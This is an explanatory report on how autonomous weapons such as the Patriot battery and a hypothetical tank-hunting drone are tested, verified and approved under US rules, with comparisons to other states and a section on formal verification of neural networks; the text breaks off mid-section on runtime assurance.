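# Testing and Verifying Autonomous Weapons: What Would Justify Trust

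## Autonomous weapons, their operators, and what justified trust means

An autonomous weapon is one that can choose and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The Patriot, a Cold War-era American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can already work this way. Armed forces now want many more such weapons, especially drones, and promise to test them first. The tests need to show how far soldiers can trust an autonomous weapon, and whether the soldiers who work with it are at least as safe as they would be if they chose the targets themselves.

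A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, and its computers track it and classify it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-autonomous mode, the crew then decide whether to fire. In autonomous mode, the system launches an interceptor by itself, while the crew watch their screens and can call off the launch or destroy the interceptor in flight. According to Razin and Alexander's *Developing AI Trust* (2024), a paper for military testers, the US Army knew of problems with using the autonomous mode against aircraft but judged it suitable against missiles, with people supervising.

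The weapon has since let an enemy missile through and shot down friendly aircraft. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot failed to engage an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles they engaged, but they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three aircrew.

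### Where the definitions draw the line

The usual definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular object or group of objects for attack. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype designed to let a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Patriot's autonomous mode fits that description.

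A semi-autonomous weapon engages only what an operator has selected. It may do almost everything else, including finding, tracking and ranking potential targets, timing the shot and steering to the target. But the operator must select a specific target or group, such as one flight of aircraft or one formation of tanks, and naming a model of tank is not enough. A drone ordered to hunt any tank of that model in a given area is therefore autonomous, even though a person wrote the orders.

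Homing missiles that crews fire and then no longer control are hard to classify. The department counts them as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on, so the category depends on the crew's procedures as much as on the hardware. If a crew fired the same missile carelessly into a crowded strait, the missile could home in on a ship nobody had chosen. Testers therefore have to test the procedures as well as the missile.

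The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had the task of updating the directive in 2022, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. Many officials believe it does. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Testers who believed this would expect a person to catch the weapon's mistakes even where the rules allow it to operate without one.

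Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 text referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 text drops "human" and defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. That definition is too narrow for questions of safety. The term has to cover anyone who launches the weapon, supervises it or works beside it, because all of them are exposed to its errors.

The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets. None depends on how advanced the weapon is, so a decades-old missile battery counts as autonomous, while a sophisticated drone that waits for a person to pick its target does not. The Service also notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition.

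In 2026 the definitions came into dispute. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should widen the definition of "autonomous weapon". It says people still picture a drone or missile when they read the term, while the decision to strike is moving into software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and commands many drones at once. Its proposed definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software commanding one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. Horowitz told NOTUS that the drafters of the current directive meant it to adapt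 to new technology.

Testing is a stronger reason than wording to widen the definition. CSIS accepts that the existing definition is already based on function, so it arguably covers software that selects and engages targets. But what testers have to examine is still unsettled. If they test the drone and leave out the software that sends it its targets, the drone can pass every trial and still attack the wrong vehicle. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves room for that gap because it covers systems that act physically in the world and excludes decision aids that do not.

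Sources use "autonomous" inconsistently, which makes the argument harder to follow. CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, meaning one that takes a goal, plans its route, finds its target and chooses how to strike, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, CSIS describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The directive's threshold for autonomy is much lower than the one in CSIS's first statement, and the Patriot meets it.

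### Checking a weapon against its specification and against the world

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Suppose the Patriot's specification lists the speeds and flight paths that mark an object as a ballistic missile. Engineers would verify the software by confirming that it applies those criteria correctly.

Validation means checking that both the system and its specification suit the real task. If the specified limits were wrong for airspace crowded with allied jets, software that applied them perfectly would pass verification and still fire at those jets. This is a concern for autonomous weapons because the Department of Defense reports that written requirements for their behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test.

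Engineers do developmental testing while they are still designing and building a system, to find faults and measure progress. For the Patriot, this could mean running simulated aircraft tracks through the software to see which ones it mislabels. Operational testing comes later and puts typical users in realistic conditions. An ordinary army crew could run the battery while friendly aircraft pass overhead and a team playing the enemy tries to deceive the radar. Verification and validation can happen in both stages, because a developmental test may reveal that the specification was wrong and an operational test may reveal a coding error.

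For the Patriot's testing before 2003, Razin and Alexander list a few test flights that ended in an intercept of an aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft in tracking exercises and hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war. No test programme could fly that many, so the gap alone does not discredit the testing. It is more serious that many of the real flights had features absent from every test, live or simulated. These flights were outside the weapon's operating envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers had designed and tested it, and the crews had no way to see where that envelope ended.

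Autonomy also changes who is responsible for safety. When a soldier aims and fires, the soldier bears much of that responsibility. The Department of Defense observes that with an autonomous system, responsibility and risk shift from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. Operators then depend on other people's choices, perhaps made years earlier, about what to test.

### Trustworthiness, trust and the fit between them

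A weapon's trustworthiness is how well it performs and how safely it fails, while trust is a state of mind in the person who uses it. A person can decline to trust a system and still "acknowledge it is trustworthy", as one British defence analyst says in *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024).

Definitions in the White House memorandum help break trustworthiness into parts. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. Controllability is the ability to monitor the system and correct it. A Patriot needs reliability to hit a familiar type of ballistic missile and robustness to cope with an aircraft unlike any in the tests. The abort control is part of controllability.

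In 2003 the crews had that control, but it did not help. According to Razin and Alexander, they had the time and the means to examine the tracks, see that these were not missiles and stop the engagements, but did not because their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it. Many other things also had to go wrong in each case. Still, the power to stop an engagement is little protection if operators do not doubt the system.

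Users have calibrated trust when their trust in a weapon matches its trustworthiness. Users who trust it too much follow it when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. Too little trust is also dangerous, because a crew that switches off the autonomous mode for fear of hitting friendly aircraft may lose the seconds it needs against a real missile. Designers therefore should not try to make users trust a system as much as possible. Razin and Alexander add that vendors and contractors generally have an interest in maximizing trust, and they want testers to measure trust and trustworthiness separately.

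Trustworthiness also varies with the task and the surroundings. The Patriot stopped nine missiles out of nine but was poor at telling a missile from a friendly jet. Razin and Alexander think that the crews' confidence from its earlier successes carried over to this second task and contributed to the shootings. Even for stopping missiles the record was thin, because a system that failed in a quarter of its engagements would still produce nine successes in a row about one time in thirteen.

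Calibration alone is too weak a standard because nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, and a crew might arrive at the right level of trust by luck. Trust is justified when it matches what the evidence supports for a stated task under stated conditions. Official papers tend to use the term "justified confidence", and the Department of Defense directive says that testing, together with training and doctrine, should provide "sufficient confidence". What counts as sufficient depends on the person's role. A developmental tester needs to see how the algorithms work. An operator can do without most of that detail but has to know what the weapon is for and when to expect it to work.

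Military personnel often trust systems for reasons other than evidence. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard held ten hour-long interviews, mostly with British military and defence research staff. People in less senior posts, many of them in land forces, tended towards complete trust. Pilots wanted to keep control themselves, and technical staff preferred to continue evaluating the system as they used it. One engineer with 23 years in the air force described trust that comes from the chain of command: "I trust something because I'm told to." Ten interviews cannot show how common that attitude is, and the researchers call their typology illustrative. But if an order can produce trust, testers cannot treat a crew's trust as evidence about the weapon.

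### How autonomy can harm operators, and how it can protect them

An autonomous weapon can make its own side less safe in four ways.

- It strikes its own crew. A drone that has lost its target and keeps searching might settle on the vehicle that launched it.
- It strikes other friendly forces, as the Patriots did in 2003. The aircrew who died had neither launched nor supervised the weapon, so a count of harm to operators alone would leave them out.
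- It fails when people depend on it, as at Dhahran.
- It leads people into danger that they would otherwise have avoided. A unit that believes an automatic gun covers its flank may camp in the open and post fewer sentries.

The directive's terms cover these cases unevenly. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, which includes both the crew and friendly aircraft. A failure is any loss of intended function, whether from bad code, jamming or a confused user. Yet the department explains "minimizing" failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A battery that never fires has no unintended engagements, so Dhahran would show up only in tests of reliability and effectiveness, which the directive also requires. The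 case of the unit camped in the open might not show up anywhere, since its gun may work exactly as often as the tests predicted.

Friendly fire has drawn the most political attention. A week after the White House order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary that a hurried update that cut back safeguards would put American troops and their allies at risk. He also raised the possibility that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing a friendly-fire incident so that the host country would restrict American use of its bases or airspace. He cited no case of this, but asked whether the department had studied it.

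However, autonomy has one large benefit, which is that it can take people out of the danger area. CSIS reports that after the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026, the operation to rescue its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, a rescue that an uncrewed aircraft would not have needed.

Much of that benefit, however, comes from removing the crew, which a remotely piloted aircraft also does. Autonomy can add to it because a remotely flown drone needs a continuous radio link, which jamming, terrain or distance can break. A single strike by a small drone in Ukraine typically occupies three to six people. A drone that can finish its task alone lets those people work from farther back and may need fewer of them. The gain depends on the weapon and on how a force uses it. A Patriot crew, for example, stays with the battery even in autonomous mode.

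## What official rules require before an autonomous weapon is fielded

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches an area for one model of tank and attacks any it finds. Since no operator selects the individual tank, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Under the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the Army fields it. Most of the testing happens between the two approvals, and lawyers review the drone before each one.

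Those steps come from the January 2023 version of the directive. The White House ordered an update by early September 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the department has issued it.

| Stage | Main rule | Who runs it and who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Directive 3000.09 | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, approve |
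| Developmental testing | Directive 3000.09, with the 2025 guidebook as advice | The Army runs the tests; for some of the largest programmes the under secretary for research and engineering approves the test strategy |
| Operational testing | Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 | The Army's operational test agency runs the tests; the Pentagon's director of operational testing approves the plans for major programmes and any others under the office's oversight |
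| Before fielding | Directive 3000.09 | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman, approve |

### The two senior reviews

In formal development, engineers start building the real product instead of trying out technologies. There is little to test before then, so the Department of Defense has the reviewers check the design and the plans. The design must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgement. If the drone cannot finish its attack within the time and area they intended, it must break off or get further input from them. Its targeting logic and the way the Army uses the drone must account for risks to anything that is not a target. The reviewers also confirm that the Army plans to verify and test the drone to a standard that reflects how bad an unintended engagement could be.

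Before fielding, the reviewers check that the Army has demonstrated that the drone's controls, doctrine and training allow people to exercise judgement in practice. The Army must also show that it can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct bad behaviour that turns up in service. It also needs a way to monitor changes in the surroundings, in the incoming data and in how troops use the drone. Tests have to "assess" reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, but the directive gives no figure that the drone must reach.

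Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, so the Army could not avoid the second review by sending a trial batch to a war. Exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, although soldiers work beside the weapon during those too.

An approval covers only the version of the drone that the reviewers considered. A version with substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures needs both reviews again. The directive does not define "substantially". If the Army retrained the recognition software to find a second model of tank, new reviews would seem necessary because the set of targets would have changed. If it retrained the software on more pictures of the same tank, the need for new reviews would be less clear, even though the new version might make different mistakes.

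The department's criteria are public, but there is no public example of how much evidence satisfied them. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The outlet said this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or that the department had granted waivers to those that did. When the department reissued the directive in 2023, it was still unclear whether any weapon had gone through the review.

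### Exemptions and waivers

The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by selecting only materiel;
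- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example a beam that disables a vehicle's electronics.

The tank-hunting drone fits none of these exemptions, because it attacks instead of defending and its force is lethal. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably be exempt from senior review, since a crew supervises it and it fires at missiles and aircraft. The case for exempting such systems is that missile defence leaves people very little time to choose targets, and armed forces have decades of experience with it. But Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 while being used this way, and the crew supervision on which the exemption relies did not prevent it.

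Counter-drone weapons can fall into the same group, and there is pressure to approve them faster. In November 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a corrected version of guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding them, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

An exempt weapon must still be tested. Officials must also document why it is exempt, before development and again before fielding, and commanders need approval to use it outside the exemption. The directive's exclusions include mines, cyber weapons, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. For example, the directive does not cover an unarmed drone that finds tanks and passes their positions to a missile battery, even if the drone's mistakes would send the missile to the wrong vehicle.

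In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. The clause does not define urgency or set an end date for a waiver. However, it lifts only the senior review and its criteria. The directive's separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality still apply. With a waiver, officials outside the Army would lose a chance to look at the test results and refuse to field the drone.

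### Testing during development

The Department of Defense's testing requirements apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. They include verification and validation of hardware and software, realistic developmental and operational tests, repeated cyber tests and an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data.

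The duties continue after the first operational tests. Engineers describe a system like the drone as a set of operating states, such as searching, tracking, attacking and returning, with rules for moving between them. Suppose a software update lets the drone land, wait and take off again when a vehicle passes. Waiting is a new state, and the director of operational testing can order tests of how the drone behaves in it. If the update also lets a returning drone go back to attacking, it changes the rules for moving between states, which may call for a new operational test of the whole system. This change could endanger the drone's own operators, because a returning drone is flying towards them.

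The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook gives advice on developmental testing, mainly for government test teams that are independent of the developer. The department states that the guidebook "is not a directive". It describes 13 challenges, from black-box components to changing missions, and 29 methods, and includes a matrix that matches methods to challenges.

A test team following this advice would break the drone's mission into smaller tasks, such as telling the target tank from similar vehicles. It could run the drone's software on a cheap substitute aircraft before risking the real one. It would record what the software detected and what action it selected during each flight, so that testers could spot a correct attack made for the wrong reason. It would also have people try to fool the drone, and would organize the evidence into a structured argument about safety. The guidebook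 recommends repeating this cycle as the drone's abilities grow.

An Army programme could ignore much of this without breaking the directive. The guidebook's summary also lists problems with the realism, availability and adequacy of test data, and says the models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are not yet comprehensive or mature. The directive requires testers to check that the AI is robust according to its design requirements, but the department reports that such requirements are often vague or untestable, which weakens the standard by leaving testers little to check.

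### Operational testing under Manual 5000.101

After development, the Army's operational test agency has typical soldiers use the drone. The rules for this stage are in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The agency has to judge whether the drone is effective (whether soldiers can accomplish the mission with it) and suitable (whether they can operate and maintain it in the field). Live-fire testers examine how lethal the drone is and how well it survives attack. For an AI system, attacks include attempts to corrupt its data or deceive its sensors.

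The manual first requires a plan for the data. Developers and testers must document where the data came from, their quality and how well they represent the conditions of use. There must be an independent test set that the developers never see, in addition to the data they use for training and tuning and the test set they share with the testers. Otherwise a developer could adjust the recognition software until it did well on the test pictures and learn little about how it would do on new ones. The independent set must include examples unlike the training data, which for the drone might be tanks under unfamiliar camouflage or on snow.

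The Department of Defense's manual also requires tests of the AI model by itself, but it lists only what these tests "may include", whereas it lists what the data plan and the tests of the complete weapon "must include". It suggests allowing for chance in training, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models, and a good result for one may not hold for the other. It also suggests tracking the model's performance under attack. Test planners must include measures such as accuracy, but the manual sets no minimum score.

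Testers must then check the model inside the weapon for faults that it did not have on its own. For example, developers may have tested the recognition software on a large computer and then compressed it to run on the drone's small chip, and the compressed version may confuse vehicles that the original told apart. Testers must also study how the model interacts with the drone's other parts, what its errors lead to and whether unexpected behaviour emerges.

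The manual's requirements for the human-machine team are the ones that most directly affect operators' safety. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the drone's behaviour, including outside the conditions in which it should perform as expected. They must also test whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, two abilities the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked.

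Two of the manual's measures are less useful. One requires testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence" between the user and the system, but crews can be confident in a bad weapon. The other is workload, which the manual describes as how much work the system can handle. When a soldier is supervising six drones, how much the soldier can handle matters more. The manual does call elsewhere for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators, so a good test team could fill that gap.

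The agency decides how many tests to run and must define its own criteria for adequacy. The Department of Defense's two example criteria are how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the real environment. Both concern the variety of the tests, and neither specifies a number.

### AI that the manual leaves out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as pictures marked "tank" or "not a tank" for training recognition software. The Department of Defense excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", and plans to extend the manual when test procedures for them mature.

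In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error. It acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Engineers could use it to teach the drone to dodge ground fire. Generative AI produces new text, images or plans based on patterns in its training data. Large language models, the best-known kind, could turn a commander's written order into a list of areas for the drone to search.

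A drone could use all three techniques. The manual's procedures would cover the part that recognises tanks but not the part that chooses the flight path or the part that interprets the order. The last two could endanger the drone's own side even if the recognition software were perfect. Software that had learned by trial and error to dodge enemy fire might protect the drone by flying low over friendly positions, because nobody had put friendly troops in the simulator. A language model might misread a boundary in the order and send the drone into an area that friendly tanks had just entered.

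The directive still requires rigorous testing of all three parts, even though the exclusion removes the procedure for it. An Army test team would have to invent its own methods, and reviewers would have no common standard for judging them. The gap is wider for software that recommends targets but does not itself act physically. If such software ran on a language model, it would fall outside the developmental guidebook as well as the manual, and it might not count as a weapon system under the directive.

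The exclusion of generative AI has mattered more since the manual appeared. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, a US company that makes language models, in February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was thus demanding the freedom to use generative models in such weapons, although its 2024 manual had no procedures for operational testing of those models.

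The White House ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by early October 2026. It also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. White House officials will review the methods first, and the order calls for publication only "where appropriate", so parts of them may stay secret.

### Why lawyers need the test results

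Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using any new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own Department of Defense policy requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

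The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and prohibits weapons they cannot direct at a specific military target. Lawyers reviewing a rifle can examine the weapon alone, because the soldier who aims it is responsible for distinguishing targets. An autonomous drone makes that distinction itself, so lawyers have to know how often and where it makes mistakes.

Suppose tests show that the drone recognises 95% of the tanks it sees and mistakes 1% of tractors for tanks. The Army sends a group of these drones over farmland with 10 tanks and 1,000 tractors, and they examine each vehicle once. On average they attack 9.5 tanks and 10 tractors, so more than half of their attacks are on tractors. In an area with 10 tanks and 20 tractors, they would attack an average of 9.5 tanks and 0.2 tractors. A lawyer could reasonably approve the same software for the second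 area but not the first.

These error rates also hold only for conditions like those of the tests. If testers photographed the tractors in summer, the 1% figure might not apply in winter, and a legal approval that relied on it would have the same limit. Article 36 does not specify how much data a review needs or require states to publish their reviews. Retraining the software can also change its error rates. The directive requires a legal review when the department modifies a weapon, but does not specify which software updates count as modifications.

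A legal review does little to protect the weapon's own operators. The law of war mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and it barely covers accidents that kill the attacker's own soldiers. A drone that reliably spared civilians but sometimes struck its launch crew could pass the review.

### Britain, NATO, China and the United Nations

Other governments have published principles more readily than test procedures. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, compares the wording that several of them use. In Britain, the November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence rulebook on military AI in general, calls for "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's wider policy uses the term "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement that suits the context. Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so the Article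 36 review is a treaty obligation for British forces.

NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Like the American principles, they also commit members to test AI within well-defined uses throughout its life. But NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so each country decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. This could matter when allies fight together, since a British aircrew may fly within range of an American air-defence battery that British testers have never examined.

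In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which combine five features: they are lethal, act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. A tank-hunting drone with a working recall button would fall outside the ban. China expects acceptable weapons to be reliable and controllable, but the paper gives no test for either.

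The UN talks take place among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles. One provides that risk assessments and risk-reduction measures should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of weapons that use emerging technologies, but it leaves the amount and kind of testing to each state. Under a 2023 mandate, a group of experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's 2026 review conference. The Cove reports that 42 states said in a joint statement in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. But the group works by consensus, so a single government can block a stricter rule.

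### Human judgement and the amount of testing

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in published annotations (CNAS, 2023) that the 2023 revision kept the phrase unchanged, and he called it a centrepiece of the American position in the UN talks.

Leaving the phrase open can reasonably be defended, because someone supervising a missile-defence battery has seconds to act, while someone planning a tank hunt may have hours, and one fixed rule would suit neither. But a tester cannot turn the phrase into a pass mark. The directive's requirements for the controls are easier to test. Trained operators must readily understand the controls, and the system must give clear feedback on its status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A test team can measure whether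 soldiers notice that the drone has started an attack and how long they take to stop it. The senior officials must still decide whether that leaves the soldiers enough judgement.

The amount of testing is also left open. The Department of Defense asks for "rigorous" testing and "sufficient confidence", with sufficiency depending on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. That is sensible up to a point, since a lethal drone needs stronger evidence than a device that jams radios. The directive has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not include the thresholds themselves. As written, either 20 or 2,000 trial attacks could satisfy it if the reviewers were content.

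Testers must examine system safety, which the manual explains partly as minimising accidents and mistakes that could cause unnecessary harm to users. But neither the directive nor the manual requires them to compare the drone with the weapon or tactic it would replace, so the Army could meet every requirement without finding out whether the soldiers who work with the drone were safer before. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) published questions for the defence secretary, including how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from causing friendly fire against US troops. The 2023 directive deals with that danger only as one kind of unintended engagement.

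## Mathematical proof and runtime safety limits

Test flights cannot cover every situation that a tank-hunting drone will meet in service. For some questions, engineers can get around this with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. They write a precise description of how the system behaves, called a model, and define a property that it should have. Then they prove that the model has the property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) gives an example of such a property for a weapon: the gun cannot fire while its turret is still rotating.

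### Checking every state of a simple weapon

Engineers could prove the turret property by model checking, in which software goes through every state the model can reach. Suppose the turret is either still or turning and the gun is either idle or firing. The weapon starts still and idle, and follows four rules:

- The turret may start turning if the gun is idle.
- The turret may stop turning at any time.
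- The gun may start firing if the turret is still.
- The gun may stop firing at any time.

From its starting state, the weapon can move to "turning and idle" or to "still and firing". From either of those, it can only return to the start. These are all the states it can reach, so it can never be turning and firing at the same time. If a programmer forgot the condition in the first rule, the gun could start firing and the turret could then start turning. The model checker would report those two steps as a counterexample, and the programmer would know what to fix.

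Simulation and testing explore only some of a system's behaviours, whereas model checking covers all those the model allows, as Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. But the number of states grows quickly as variables are added. A weapon described by 30 on/off variables has more than a billion possible states, and real software has far more variables.

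### Proofs about neural networks

The drone's recognition software would be a neural network, which has no written rules to step through. It passes numbers through layers of simple units called nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights set during training and adds up the results. In a common design, the node then replaces any negative total with zero.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) includes a tiny network that is used here with one weight changed. The modified network has one input, x, and two nodes. Node A computes max(0, x), node B computes max(0, −x), and the output y is A + B. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

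They could start by bounding each node separately. A and B both lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because A and B cannot both be 1. So the engineers split the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, B is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, A is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every x in the range, so the engineers have proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

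The best current verifiers also work by bounding and splitting. But each node may need a split, so a network with 300 nodes could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. A useful verifier has to avoid checking nearly all of them.

Katz and colleagues managed this in 2017 for prototype networks from ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 nodes and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict". Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation cannot rule out a wrong answer somewhere between the cases tried.

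The researchers checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. They obtained 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and five checks timed out. For example, they proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. One proof on a single network took about 50 hours.

One of the counterexamples exposed a real fault, an input for which a network's advice differed from the table's. The other 35 broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. That behavior was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault lay in the specification. Formal proof verifies that a system has a specified property, but someone who knows the task still has to validate the property. Katz and colleagues left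 two problems for later work. Their software used rounded arithmetic, which could in principle produce a false proof, and they had not shown that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven verifiers, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13. The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 checks on them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per check.

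The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the 2026 competition. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The tool proved all 18 properties set for that network.

However, those 18 proofs cover much less than the size of the network suggests. Each shows that limited changes to the pixels of one photograph cannot change its label. Some proofs cover changes to a single pixel, and others cover changes to all 150,528. None shows that the original label was right, or that the label would stay the same if the object were photographed from another angle.

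Some much smaller networks are harder to verify. The overall winner settled only 123 of 200 checks on two vision transformers, a newer design of image-recognition network, with about 70,000 parameters each. Another tool reported proofs for all 200. But the people who set these checks had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier might go unnoticed.

Verifiers make mistakes. The organisers judged 94 of the fourth-place tool's results, and one of the winner's, to be wrong or to lack a valid counterexample. The runner-up, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding tool, had none. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check. Such proofs would also help military testers, who would no longer have to trust the verifier itself.

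Scale remains a problem in principle because verifying such networks is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually incomplete. Any property they prove holds, but they may fail to prove a property that is true.

Language models are harder still to verify, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A verifier that cannot look inside the model may have to try them all, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), so practical proofs need a more structured set of inputs. A drone that accepted orders only as a form with grid squares and times would be easier to verify than one that read free text.

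### From the network to a moving vehicle

Most of the competition's checks are what Kaulen and colleagues call open-loop verification, which covers a single pass through a network. Closed-loop verification covers the repeated cycle in which the network steers a vehicle, the vehicle moves, and the network responds to the new position. This comes closer to answering the question Katz and colleagues left open, whether good advice leads to safe flight.

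Engineers can study the closed loop with reachability analysis, which computes every state a system could reach. For example, an uncrewed boat might be heading straight for a crewed vessel at anchor. The boat is between 98 and 102 metres away and moving at 4 to 5 metres per second. After one second, it could be 93 to 98 metres away, and after two seconds, 88 to 94. The range widens because the uncertainty about speed adds up. After ten seconds, the range is 48 to 62 metres, so the engineers cannot rule out that the boat has come within 50 metres.

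If a neural network controls the boat, the software calculates every command the network could give for the current range of positions, then every position those commands could lead to, and repeats. The exact set of positions soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the software encloses it in a simpler, slightly larger shape. If that shape stays outside the forbidden area, the modelled boat does too. If the shape overlaps that area, the boat may still be safe, and the engineers need a tighter calculation to find out.

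### Runtime assurance

When a controller is too complex to verify, engineers can put limits around it instead. With runtime assurance, a simpler, checked component watches the controller and takes over when a safety limit is near. For the boat it would work like this:

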